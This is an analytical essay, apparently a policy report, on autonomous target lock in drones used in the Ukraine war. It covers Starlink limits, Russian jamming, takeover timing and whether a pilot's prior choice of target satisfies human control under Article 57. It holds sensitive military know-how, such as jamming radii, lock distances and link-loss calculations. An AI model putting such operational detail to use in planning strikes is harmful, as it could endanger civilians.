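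The effects varied between units. One near Huliaipole cancelled missions, while an officer of the Azov brigade told NV that the slowdown was not critical. FPV crews noticed nothing because their drones don't use satellites.

According to Zoria (2026), in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, the limit lasted ten days and then returned in November, and nobody in Washington would say who had ordered it the first time. Musk said the US government decides such limits, NV reported. On 27 November, a senior member of the Ukrainian military told Myronyshena that the restriction applied only over Russian-occupied territory, where middle strike drones fly many of their missions. Another military source described very high drone losses on some missions. These sources wanted the limit lifted, so they may have stressed the worst cases, but President Volodymyr Zelensky also confirmed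 the restrictions were still in place.

A decision in another country can prevent an operator from taking over to stop an attack, even if the operator is properly trained and the drone works perfectly.

### Can Russia jam Starlink?

People once thought drones that used Starlink could not be jammed (Events in Ukraine, *Satellites and drones*, 2026). In July 2026, four Ukrainian drone commanders and pilots told Reuters that Russia had installed jammers near towns and military sites, and that some could disrupt Starlink (South China Morning Post, *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink in war against Ukraine's drones*, 2026).

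Russian claims go much further. In August, an unnamed defence industry source told the state news agency TASS that Russia had "essentially blocked the skies from Starlink" wherever it needed to (*Russia begins mass production of Volna Kupol Garant EW system*). The source said the Volna Kupol Garant system aims a narrow, powerful beam at the satellites' receiving antennas, and that several devices could shut down Starlink across a whole region.

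Analysts consider the capabilities of Russia's electronic warfare system for countering Starlink overstated, according to The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War thought the announcement was probably meant to persuade Russians and the West that Russia could protect sites far behind the front, according to Радіо Свобода's *ISW прокоментував заяви Росії щодо власної системи РЕБ для протидії Starlink*.

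More modest estimates from the two sides are similar. *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers* (Mukhina, 2026) cites Beskrestnov's estimate that each jammer covers about 25 square kilometres. Rossiyskaya Gazeta gives about 20 square kilometres for a Volna Kupol Garant and describes around twenty of them covering one highway. If each jammer covers 25 square kilometres, Russia would need more than 1,000 to cover Donetsk Oblast. It can protect a depot or a stretch of road this way, but several devices could not jam a whole region.

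Ukraine treats Russia's Starlink jammers as a real threat. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast*, reports that Ukrainian units have hunted the jammers since Russia resumed using them this year, and that Ukraine said in November it had struck one in occupied Donetsk Oblast. The evidence that Russia can cut Starlink links locally is therefore fairly strong, but there is little evidence of how often it succeeds.

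Even local jamming would change what the drone's software has to do. If the 25 square kilometres form a circle centred on the target, the link fails 2.8 km from the target, and a drone flying at 120 km/h needs about 85 seconds to reach it. Even the 2,000 m range that NORDA claims for its target lock would be too short. The operator would have to mark the target from farther away, or the drone would have to find it after losing the link. Jamming of satellite links therefore creates pressure for software that can select targets as well as follow them.

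Russia has less access to satellite links than Ukraine. Its forces lost the use of Starlink at the start of 2026, and by August its own Rassvet satellites could connect drones for only about two hours a day, according to Events in Ukraine. Ukrainian analysts feared that Rassvet would provide round-the-clock coverage by mid-2027. Until then, Russia has an extra reason to build long-range drones that need no operator.

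### Comparing the designs

| | Cable | Radio with target lock | Satellite with target lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is takeover available to impact? | Yes, unless the fibre breaks | Often not, when jamming or terrain cuts the link | Not reliably, because the link may fail in the dive, under a speed limit or near a jammer |
| Over what distance? | Commonly 10 to 20 km; Russian crews speak of 50 km | About 20 to 25 km in reported strikes and tests | More than 100 km for the Hornet and up to 700 km for the FP-2 |
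| At what cost? | A reel for every flight, less payload, slower and gentler flying | $50 to $100 for the module, and a risk that the lock fails with nobody watching | A terminal lost with each drone, a larger aircraft and dependence on the provider |
| For which missions? | Dugouts, buildings, ambushes and vehicles near the front | Vehicles and other large targets near jammers, especially for less skilled pilots | Convoys, depots and air defences far behind the front |

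For a truck 10 km away, an army can usually choose a design that lets the pilot stop the attack until the last moment. If it sends a radio drone with target lock instead, it gives up the pilot's ability to take over in order to save weight, fibre or pilots' time. That tradeoff matters for any rule that would require the army to justify its choice. For a fuel depot 150 km away, no connected design in use offers the same assurance that the pilot can stop the attack. A satellite link makes it more likely that the pilot will stay connected, but the commander has to plan for losing it.

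### Does cable make autonomy unnecessary?

The case for cable is strong when the target is within the cable's length. The pilot sees the target until impact, can call off the attack if a civilian appears, and doesn't depend on software to tell one truck from another. The design is also simple, which the Institute for the Study of War gave as one reason Russia could produce it in quantity.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that cable falls short on range and numbers. They are right about range, at least for now. Even a 100 km reel would not reach many of the FP-2's targets, and the drone would trail a fragile line across 100 km of roads, woods and power lines.

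The number of drones each operator can control is a less decisive argument. Autonomous functions let one operator control more drones at once, a benefit stressed by Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics, according to 24 Канал. Cable makers are also working on this. 3DTech's Hydra system runs up to five fibre-optic drones from a single console, and Ukrainian units already use it, RBC-Ukraine reported in September 2026. A pilot could keep several drones waiting along a road and attack with them one after another, but could not steer all five by hand into a moving convoy at the same time. Autonomy therefore keeps its advantage for simultaneous attacks, but that advantage comes from a shortage of pilots and would remain even without Russian jamming.

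The company is also testing Hydra with remote control over Starlink. The satellite terminal can then stay on the ground near the launch site, where it doesn't tilt or exceed a speed limit, while the fibre carries the signal through the jamming around the target. Pilots could work farther from the front and still take over the drone, as long as both the satellite link and the cable held.

An army can also put target lock on a fibre-optic drone. The software would hold the aim for an inexperienced pilot, who could still watch the cross-hairs and intervene if they slid from a military truck to an ambulance. This would cost more than either system alone, but it would give the pilot help with steering without the loss of control that jamming usually causes.

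## When taking back control stops being possible

After a pilot marks a truck and the drone begins its dive, a child may step out from behind the truck, or the cross-hairs may slide onto the car next to it. The pilot then needs to take back control from the software or stop the attack, which is called a takeover. In a handback, the software returns control to the pilot, usually because it has encountered a problem.

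The last point of intervention is the latest moment when an operator's command can still change the outcome. The unattended interval is the time between that moment and impact. An artillery crew reaches the last point of intervention when it fires. A drone pilot using target lock often reaches it some seconds after turning the lock on, and may not know that it has passed.

Returning control to the pilot rarely helps during an attack. CSIS describes one planned use in a system that The Fourth Law was testing in early 2025. The software would aim and drop a bomb, then the pilot would regain control and fly the drone home. That works because the dangerous part of the mission is over by then. If a drone loses its target 100 m from a jammer, the pilot may have no link through which to take back control.

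### Four reasons a takeover fails

Operators sometimes cannot take back control because their commands cannot reach the drone. When one crew's Bumblebee lost its signal while diving at a warehouse, it went on "free of their command", according to The New York Times. A second drone was streaming the attack, so the crew could see the strike but had no way to stop it.

The operator may also lose the drone's video. ArmyInform, the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency, described a Leleka reconnaissance drone crew that lost the video first, tried to climb out of the interference, and soon lost the command link as well. In an attack, a pilot who had lost only the video could still order the drone to abort, but could not tell whether there was a reason to. An army could tell its pilots to abort whenever the video fails, but it would then lose many of the attacks it bought target lock to carry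 out.

In other cases, too little time remains for the operator to intervene. The Lancet that locked on to an armoured vehicle in early 2024 swerved only at the last minute, according to the Institute for the Study of War. If the software was steering, an operator with a perfect link might still have been too slow. The NORDA test pilot twice turned his drone away just before it reached an SUV, but he knew beforehand that he would.

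Finally, a drone may be designed to accept no commands. Meduza reports that the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antennas for an operator link. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Serhii Beskrestnov examined another drone that neither sent nor received signals. Operators cannot intervene after launching such drones.

These failures need different remedies. A stronger radio might have let the Bumblebee's crew call the drone back, but it would not have helped a Lancet operator with half a second to react, and it can't help a drone that has no receiver.

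### How long the link lasts after lock

The time available for a takeover depends on four quantities. Call the distance at which the pilot locks on d, the radius of the jamming around the target r, the drone's speed v, and the total delay τ. The delay covers the time for the picture to reach the pilot, for the pilot to react and for the command to travel back. Then:

- time to intervene = (d − r)/v − τ
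- time inside the jamming = r/v

TAF Drones claims a 500 m range for stationary targets at speeds of up to 120 km/h, Kyiv Post reports. At 120 km/h, a drone covers about 33 m a second. If the target has a portable jammer with a radius of 300 m, the highest figure CSIS gives, the link works for the first 200 m, or 6 seconds. The drone then flies the last 300 m without it in 9 seconds. If the total delay is 3 seconds, an assumption examined below, the pilot has only the first 3 seconds after lock to notice a reason to stop.

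The table repeats the calculation for a lock at 2 km and for jamming that covers the whole area. In the area-wide cases, the jamming cuts the link just after the pilot locks on, which could happen if the enemy switches on a large jammer only after spotting the drone. The last two columns show how far a person walking at 5 km/h and a vehicle driving at 50 km/h would move while the drone flies without a link to the pilot.

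| Lock distance and jamming | Link after lock | Time to intervene, with a 3 s delay | Drone flies alone | Person walks | Vehicle drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m, 300 m jammer | 6 s | 3 s | 9 s | 13 m | 125 m |
| 2 km, 300 m jammer | 51 s | 48 s | 9 s | 13 m | 125 m |
| 500 m, area-wide jamming | 0 s | None | 15 s | 21 m | 210 m |
| 2 km, area-wide jamming | 0 s | None | 60 s | 83 m | 830 m |

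When the jammer is small, locking on at 2 km instead of 500 m gives the pilot 45 more seconds to call off the attack, although the drone still flies the last 9 seconds without the pilot's control. But under area-wide jamming, the longer lock distance increases the danger to anyone near the target, because the drone can continue its attack for a full minute after losing the link.

If the jamming reaches beyond the lock distance, the formula gives a negative number, and the pilot has no working link to mark the target, let alone call off the attack. Even a portable jammer can reach beyond the 150 m range that TAF claims for moving targets. If a moving truck carried one, the jammer would cut the link before the drone came close enough for the pilot to mark the truck.

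Flying slower gives the pilot more time to intervene, but the drone also spends longer without a link. At 60 km/h, the drone in the first row would keep its link for 12 seconds after lock, which would raise the time to intervene from 3 to 9 seconds. It would then fly alone for 18 seconds instead of 9. At any speed, it covers 60 percent of the distance after lock without a link. Flying faster shortens the time without a link but leaves the pilot less time to intervene beforehand. At 240 km/h, the 3-second delay would leave no time to intervene.

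The calculation assumes that the drone flies straight at constant speed towards a jammer beside the target, and that the link works perfectly up to the edge of the jamming. In practice, links break up gradually, a drone may accelerate as it dives, and hills or buildings can cut the signal earlier. The figures are therefore better for comparing situations than for predicting when a particular pilot will lose control.

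They also leave out the time the drone needs to turn. Moving 5 m sideways at an assumed acceleration of 10 m/s² takes a second, during which the drone flies another 33 m towards the target. A pilot who resumes manual steering needs the link throughout the turn. A single abort command could still work if it arrived just before the link failed and the software could complete the abort by itself.

### What can change while the drone flies alone

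If the link fails 9 seconds before the drone reaches a truck, a person can walk to the truck from a house 13 m away in that time. A bus 125 m up the road can also reach the truck before the drone does.

The target may move too. A working lock follows a truck wherever it goes, so a truck the pilot marked on an empty stretch of road may be among houses when the drone hits it. In the 60-second case, the truck could drive 830 m, far enough to enter a village. The drone would still hit the vehicle the pilot chose, but the pilot's judgement about who was nearby would be a minute old.

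If it takes 3 seconds to see a danger and get a command to the drone, the pilot can't respond to one that appears in the last 3 seconds before the link fails. With a 300 m jammer, the pilot can therefore respond only to dangers that appear at least 12 seconds before impact. In those 12 seconds, a walking person covers 17 m and the vehicle about 167 m.

Many of these changes will be harmless. On a road used only by military traffic, for example, the next vehicle to arrive may be another legitimate target. The risk to civilians during the same 9 seconds is much higher outside a shop.

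### Is the radio delay really two or three seconds?

Signal latency of two to three seconds, as CSIS estimates, would use up a third to a half of the 6 seconds of working link in the 500 m case before the pilot had reacted. CSIS gives no measurement to support the figure, and latencies measured on other drones are far lower.

Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *ReDrone5G*, flew a camera drone using two 5G mobile networks. On a commercial network in Turkey, video took an average of 78 milliseconds to arrive, and the round trip for a command and its acknowledgement took 98 milliseconds. On a private network in Norway, the figures were 43 and 68 milliseconds. *AirSwarm* (2025) reports a longer video delay of about 175 milliseconds for a cheap Wi-Fi drone hovering 10 m away, with commands taking 26 milliseconds. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (Cherpillod, Mintchev and Floreano, 2017) describes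 a test with equipment closer to an FPV pilot's, where the video delay was about 48 milliseconds with goggles and an FPV camera.

None of these drones was flying through jamming, and those on the commercial 5G network stayed within 100 m. Mehmood and colleagues' figures may also leave out some of the camera's own delay, because they started timing in the drone's video system. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) recommends measuring from the camera sensor to the screen, because the camera's frame rate and video compression can add significantly to the network delay. But even if doubled, every figure above would still be well under half a second.

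The timing of pilots' eye movements is another reason to doubt the higher figure. In *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021) tracked the eyes of 21 experienced FPV pilots in a racing simulator. The pilots first looked at each gate about 1.5 seconds before reaching it. With a two-second video delay, the drone would have reached the gate before they looked at it. Attack pilots make fewer sharp turns, but the window strike described earlier would have been just as hard with that delay.

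If the CSIS figure doesn't come from relayed links, the people interviewed may have counted the pilot's reaction time in it. For a direct radio link, 0.2 seconds for the video and the command together is a more reasonable assumption. For an operator working from another city, the higher figure could be right, and it would leave 0.3 to 1.3 seconds to intervene in the 500 m case. At 2 km, the pilot would still have about 45 seconds, so the disagreement hardly matters.

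### How quickly can a person take over?

The pilot's reaction time usually adds much more delay than the radio link. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza found that about 220 milliseconds passed between a drone racing pilot's eye movement and the matching steering command. Those pilots were already flying and knew what they were trying to do. A pilot who has handed the dive to software has to notice a problem, understand it and decide to stop, more like a driver in a partly automated car.

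In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles about self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over when they meet a situation they can't handle. They define takeover time as the interval between this request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. An earlier analysis they cite, of 520 cases from the literature, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from four car manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real cars.

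The average reaction time is a poor basis for designing a weapon that many people will use, because a sizeable minority of drivers need much longer. Busy scenes also slow people down. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to react in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A crowded street might slow a drone pilot in a similar way, just when a mistake would be most dangerous.

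Researchers call the time a car gives its driver to take back control the "time budget". They have often used 7 seconds, but some of the studies in the review found this too short for many drivers. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes predicting how long each driver will need and then adding a buffer. In the studies where Liang and colleagues could calculate it, the buffer averaged 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The total is more than 8.5 seconds, but the pilot in the 500 m example has a working link for 6.

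The comparison with drivers would be too harsh if a pilot could stop an attack by pressing one button. A driver needs the buffer to steer round an obstacle and settle back into traffic, while a pilot may only have to send an abort command. FPV pilots are also likely to be watching the video when they lock on, with their hands on or near the controller, whereas many of the drivers in the experiments were reading, watching videos or talking on the phone.

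The pilot's task is also harder because the car warns the driver that something is wrong, whereas a pilot may have to notice unaided that the lock has shifted to a similar truck. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza point out that a drone pilot also has more to control than a driver, using four inputs to manage movement in three dimensions while seeing through a single camera with a limited view. A pilot who resumes manual flight in the middle of a dive has to manage all of this at once.

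Drivers can usually count on an automated car to slow down before they take over, but a diving FPV drone can't stop to give its pilot time to think. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described how a remote operator would take over an automated car that had met a problem. The car would first put itself in a safe state, probably by stopping, and the operator would then connect and assess the situation.

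Driving research is least useful for understanding the decision itself. A driver who sees an obstacle has every reason to avoid it, but a drone pilot has to judge from a small, poor picture whether the figure beside a truck is a soldier or a civilian. The pilot may then have to give up an attack they chose a few seconds earlier and may have spent 15 minutes flying towards. There appear to be no published measurements of how long drone pilots take to do this.

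The 3-second delay in the table combines about 0.2 seconds for the radio with the 2.72-second average from driving. It is a reasonable middle value for a pilot paying attention to one drone. An expert might need only one second to respond to an obvious danger, while an operator supervising several drones could easily need more than the 6 seconds the link lasts.

### Can operators override the software?

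In its summary, CSIS says that operators in Ukraine can currently "override autonomous functions", which it says keeps critical ethical judgements under human control. But in its account of VGI-9, the pilot can only make "microadjustments" after the drone locks onto a target, and only while the link works. The same report says this kind of guidance is useful because the drone can lock on from outside the jammed area and continue "without a human in the loop".

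Moving the aim from a tank's front to its engine is a correction, while calling off the attack because the tank has stopped beside an ambulance would be an override. CSIS's account of the VGI-9 doesn't mention an override, though the system may have an abort command that CSIS left out. A pilot might also be able to make the drone miss with a series of small corrections, depending on how much movement the software allows.

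The summary mostly concerns decisions to engage a target, so "override" might refer to what the operator can do before locking on. That reading fits the VGI-9 account, in which a person chooses the target and can refuse to attack until then. The summary might also describe a range of systems, some of which do allow a full takeover, as NORDA's test showed. On either reading, the assurance is weakest under jamming, which is the situation armies buy target lock for. An operator with a working link may be able to override the software, but jamming removes that ability even if policy, training and the operator's intentions stay the same.

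### LITAVR: a pilot with two controls left

An operator may keep only partial control of a drone once it starts steering itself. LITAVR is a Ukrainian drone, made by F-Drones, that mainly intercepts other drones. According to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR*, published by the news site Censor.NET, the system highlights a target from up to 2 km away. The operator checks the target and presses "Intercept", and the drone flies to it on its own. The pilot can still control the drone's thrust and detonate it.

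*Intercepting targets at 350 km/h*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives a slightly different account, in which the pilot controls "only the speed" during the final phase and everything else is automatic. The ministry may have been describing only flight control, which doesn't include detonation. In both accounts, the pilot can't guide the drone to another target but may be able to stop it from reaching the current one.

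Cutting thrust and detonating early are more useful against a target in the air than one on a road. If an interceptor chasing a fast drone loses thrust, the target can fly away from it. Detonating early, high above empty fields, also ends the attack with little danger to anyone. If a pilot cuts the thrust of a drone diving at a truck, it may still fall close to the truck. Detonating it 50 m short might save a person beside the truck but injure someone else below. The Ministry of Defence says LITAVR can also strike ground targets, so this difference could matter for it too.

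The interceptor's pilot may also have more time. If LITAVR chases a 180 km/h attack drone at 300 km/h, it closes the gap at 120 km/h, so a lock at 2 km leaves 60 seconds before impact. In a head-on approach, the gap would close at 480 km/h, leaving 15 seconds. The pilot loses both remaining controls if the link fails, but the link is more likely to last in the many interceptions that take place over Ukrainian-held ground, farther from Russia's front-line jammers.

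In July 2026 F-Drones presented a more automated version. The interceptor takes off, navigates to the target and locks on by itself, according to LB.ua's *F-Drones unveils what it says is world's first fully autonomous quadcopter interceptor* (2026). Several hundred metres from the target, it slows down and keeps tracking until an operator, who can be anywhere in the world, gives the order to intercept. Combat trials had not yet begun.

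This version automates more of the flight than an ordinary target lock does, but the operator decides later. If the gap is closing at 120 km/h, an operator who confirms the target at 300 m decides 9 seconds before impact. With the earlier version, an operator who locked on at 2 km in the same chase decided a minute before impact. The drone also waits for the operator's answer, so a slow operator loses time or perhaps the target, but can still refuse.

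An arrangement in which the operator must approve the attack needs a link that works close to the target. If the target is a truck with a jammer that reaches 300 m, a drone waiting inside that range would never receive the order to attack. It would have to request approval from outside the range, then fly the last 9 seconds without contact with the operator.

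## Whether choosing the target beforehand is enough human control

When jamming cuts the link nine seconds before impact, nobody can stop the drone, but a person has already chosen its target. Ukrainian officials, units and manufacturers generally treat that choice as human control. Pavlov and Hunder report Ukraine's position that a human, not AI, must make any decision to strike. The Azov officer quoted earlier described a similar policy for his corps' Hornet drones. In *The Fourth Law*, Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes the TFL-1 module, made by the company of that name, as striking "a target selected by the operator".

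These people state the conclusion more often than the reasons for it. Put together, their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A person identified this particular object as a target.
2. The software only carries out that choice.
3. The time between the choice and the impact is short.
4. Nobody can recall an artillery shell or many homing missiles either, and armies treat those as weapons under human control.
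5. The attack is therefore under human control.

Lorenz Meier of Auterion made a claim close to the fourth step when he said that none of this was new, but he was comparing technology and prices, not ethics.

The argument has some support from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and wants much stricter rules for autonomous weapons. The ICRC defines these as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), "locking on" to a target that somebody has already defined doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous. The ICRC's main worry is that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. A pilot who has marked a truck knows which object will be attacked, and knows the time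 and place fairly closely.

This settles what to call a drone with target lock, but not whether the pilot has enough control over it, because the ICRC's paper doesn't analyse such weapons. The ordinary law on attacks still applies to them.

### Did a person really identify the target?

Locking on from farther away can give more time to call off an attack, but it also means choosing the target from a worse picture, and a pilot can mark a distant speck without knowing what it is. Even a sharp picture can mislead. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, by a reporter who accompanied drone units in Ukraine, describes soldiers wearing civilian clothes so that drones won't detect them.

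Defenders of target lock can answer that the pilot rarely identifies the target without help from a reconnaissance crew, a commander or a navigator. Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), whose authors include two legal officers of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, recommends confirming a target with at least two independent sources where feasible. Several people with a better camera may well identify a truck more reliably than a pilot in the last seconds of a dive.

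But the pilot still has to mark the same truck that the others identified, and it still has to be a lawful target. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) states that attackers don't need to be certain of this, but that attacking on mere suspicion is unlawful. It adds that if time has passed since the planning, the attacker must check that nothing has changed. The last such check is often the pilot's look at the truck before locking on, which may come 15 minutes or more after the request for a strike, and the pilot can confirm little when the truck appears only as a speck.

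Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, raised a more general objection in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* He called keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. The objection is strong when the software draws a box around a truck and the operator only approves it. It is weaker for a simple target lock, because the pilot has to find the truck before the software can lock onto it.

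### Does the software only carry out the choice?

A drone's lock can slip from the chosen truck to a similar one. A manufacturer could call this a malfunction and point out that all weapons malfunction. A shell with a damaged fin or a bad fuse may kill the wrong people without anyone concluding that the shell chose them.

Shells, however, scatter around the aim point, and gunners can estimate the spread before they fire. A drone's tracker reinterprets the scene during flight, and its errors tend to lead the drone towards objects that resemble the target. If the target is a truck, those are other vehicles, probably with people in them. A tracker that switches to the wrong object one time in fifty could therefore be more dangerous than a shell that goes astray equally often.

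The ICRC does not class precision-guided munitions as autonomous, but it argues that an attacker using one has to understand its guidance system to judge whether an attack is lawful when the enemy is using countermeasures. By the same reasoning, a commander who uses target lock on a busy road ought to know how often the lock switches to another vehicle in traffic, but no public figure exists for this.

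The best reply is to compare target lock with the pilot it replaces. A jammed, hand-flown drone can also crash among civilians with its explosive on board. If a typical pilot hits 12 percent of the time, a unit misses about seven times for every truck it hits. If target lock hits 75 percent of the time, the unit misses once for every three trucks. At those rates, target lock puts civilians at greater risk per truck hit only if each of its misses is more than 22 times as likely to hurt a civilian as a pilot's miss.

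The margin shrinks if the sellers' figures are too high. If a skilled pilot hits 40 percent of the time and the lock 60 percent, then for the same number of hits, the lock is more dangerous once its misses are over 2.25 times as likely to hurt a civilian. That seems quite possible where hand-flown drones that miss would mostly fall in empty fields. In a town, where a drone falling anywhere may hurt someone, the lock is more likely to remain safer.

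The calculation also assumes that the unit would attack the same trucks with or without the guidance. But Mex considered his strike impossible without it. For a strike like his, the alternative might have been no attack, in which case all of the drone's risk to civilians would be additional.

Accuracy is a good reason to prefer target lock, but it doesn't show that a human controls the attack, because a drone that chose its own targets could also be very accurate. Anyone who defends target lock on accuracy alone is no longer arguing that the pilot's choice makes it acceptable.

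### Shells, missiles and the length of the interval

In the earlier examples, the drone flew without a link for between nine seconds and a minute. An artillery shell with an assumed average speed of 350 m a second takes 57 seconds to travel 20 km, which is about as long as the longest of those periods. Few people would say that artillery is out of human control because of its flight time.

A locked drone follows an object, though, while a shell flies to a fixed place. Gunners can check the map for houses near the aim point and keep watching that spot until they fire. If the target is a truck and it drives away, the shell hits an empty road or whoever has arrived in the meantime. The drone follows the truck, which spares anyone who has taken its place but may bring the explosion into a village. The comparison with a shell therefore holds up well for a parked vehicle, but for a moving one it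 depends on where the vehicle goes before the drone hits it.

Gunners also know when they give up control. A drone pilot, however, may lock on expecting several more seconds of control and put off a last careful check of the surroundings, which never happens if the link fails immediately.

Homing missiles such as the Maverick are a closer match, since they also follow an object. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that common definitions of autonomous weapons include anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar signals, and some anti-armour weapons. Someone who objects to target lock only because the drone can't be recalled would also have to object to many of the weapons armies have carried for decades.

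States have sometimes demanded other safeguards when a weapon can't be recalled. As the ICRC recounts, a 1907 treaty on naval contact mines required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions permits some weapons that scatter smaller ones, but only if each carries fewer than ten, and each smaller weapon detects and attacks a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

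An attacker can also redirect some guided weapons after release. Quéguiner retells a story from a NATO briefing in April 1999, during the bombing of Yugoslavia. A pilot had already released a weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby, so he steered the weapon into some woods. An FPV pilot using target lock may be able to do the same while the link works. Once the link fails, the drone is more like a Maverick. The comparison with missiles is therefore fair for the time the drone flies without a link, but it doesn't justify the army making that time longer than necessary.

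### What Article 57 requires

Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. To spare civilians, they must also take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, and must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

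The article also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack already under way if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Quéguiner reads this as a personal duty for everyone who carries out an attack. If an aircrew sees a red cross on a building that its orders describe as a command centre, the crew must suspend the attack and report back.

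The meaning of this duty is unclear for a drone without a link. A pilot who has lost the video can't see a new danger to civilians, and if the crew of a second drone sees a bus arrive, nobody can cancel the attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated that the duty binds only people with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack", according to ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*. On that reading, the duty binds no one while the drone is out of contact.

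This is sensible for the individual pilot, since it would be unfair to blame a pilot for failing to do something impossible. But if the same reasoning also excused the army, it could free itself of the duty by buying drones without receivers.

The duties that apply before the attack limit this loophole. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If another weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce harm to civilians, the attacker may have to use it. The ICRC makes this argument about weapons that select their own targets, but the rule on choosing weapons applies to every attack, including one that uses target lock.

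Suppose a unit wants to hit a truck on a road that civilians also use, and has both fibre-optic drones and radio drones with target lock. The pilot can stop a fibre-optic drone at any point before impact, which seems a strong reason to use it, but lawyers disagree about whether an attacker ever has to use the weapon that allows more care. Quéguiner concludes that states need not buy the most precise weapons, but must use those they have when practically possible. He also quotes scholars and an Australian military manual that leave the choice largely to the commander, as long as the attack is otherwise lawful.

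Even on Quéguiner's view, the unit might have a defence. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances, and fibre-optic drones may be scarce. A poor pilot might also miss more often when steering a fibre-optic drone than when using an automatic target lock. The unit would then be choosing between a weapon that someone can stop and one that is more likely to hit the right vehicle, and Article 57 has no formula for comparing them.

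The duty also shifts earlier, to launch or lock. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that the user must then allow for every reasonably foreseeable change before the strike. The same approach makes sense for target lock. The pilot often can't predict when jamming will cut the link, so it is safest to assume the link will fail immediately after the lock.

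In the earlier examples of area-wide jamming, the pilot would have to consider any vehicle within 210 m of the truck when locking on from 500 m, or within 830 m when locking on from 2 km. A pilot could manage this on an empty military track, but not in a town while looking through one narrow camera. Locking on in a town is therefore hard to justify unless other people are watching the streets and can warn the pilot beforehand.

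However, precautions taken in advance cover only foreseeable dangers, and the duty to cancel an attack exists partly to protect civilians from the others. The ICRC notes that instructions issued before an attack are not enough, because the obligation to cancel continues while the attack is under way. If nobody can stop a drone after it locks onto a target, the best an attacker can do is make all the checks at the moment of lock. This still protects civilians less than making the same checks and keeping a working link to the drone afterward.

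### Three things that could happen after the lock

Three imagined attacks make the difference easier to judge. In each, as in the earlier example, the drone locks on at 500 m while flying at 120 km/h, the target has a 300 m jammer, and the pilot can't respond to anything in the last 12 seconds.

In the first case, a civilian car pulls alongside a military truck. The truck is still a lawful target, so a pilot with a working link would have to call off the attack only if the expected harm to the people in the car was excessive compared with the value of destroying the truck. The law might let the pilot continue if the truck was carrying air-defence missiles, but not if it was carrying blankets.

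If the car arrives after the link fails, nobody can weigh the harm to its passengers against the value of destroying the truck. Choosing the truck beforehand is then enough control only if the pilot had little reason to expect a car, as on a road that only the army uses. On a main road, a car may be outside the magnified picture when the pilot marks the truck, so a careful pilot would look at the wider view first and judge the attack as though a car might already be beside the truck.

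In the second attack, the pilot has locked on to a soldier, who then drops his rifle and raises his hands. A soldier who clearly surrenders is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and attacking him is unlawful if the attacker recognises or should recognise this. The ICRC points out that a person's status can change within seconds and that no single sign of surrender has an agreed meaning. For example, some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A pilot might misread the gesture even with good video, and can't see it at all without video.

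Artillery can't accept a surrender either, which is a serious counterargument, but soldiers know that nobody can see them through a shell. An FPV drone has a camera, so a soldier facing one has good reason to think that a pilot can see him. Geneva Call even recommends using drones to give surrendering soldiers instructions where feasible. If jamming has cut the link, a soldier who stands still with his hands up because he trusts that someone is watching makes himself easier to hit.

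This is the hardest of the three attacks to reconcile with the idea that choosing the target beforehand is enough. The soldier was a lawful target only while he was fighting, and he could stop at any moment. A truck can't surrender, and one that a drone has locked onto remains a lawful target even if the soldiers inside climb out with their hands up. The attacker may no longer target those soldiers, but they are in danger while they stand next to the truck. Article 57's rule on excessive harm doesn't clearly protect them, because it refers to civilians.

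The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, largely because a person's status changes quickly. It hasn't proposed extending the ban to target lock, but the same reason counts against locking on to a person when the link is likely to fail.

In the third attack, an ambulance passes between the drone and the truck. If the drone is descending in a straight line from a height of 60 m, an ambulance 2.7 m tall can block its path only within about 22 m of the truck. The drone covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, so a collision is very unlikely. A more worrying possibility is that the ambulance could hide the truck from the camera for about a second, and the software might then start to follow the ambulance.

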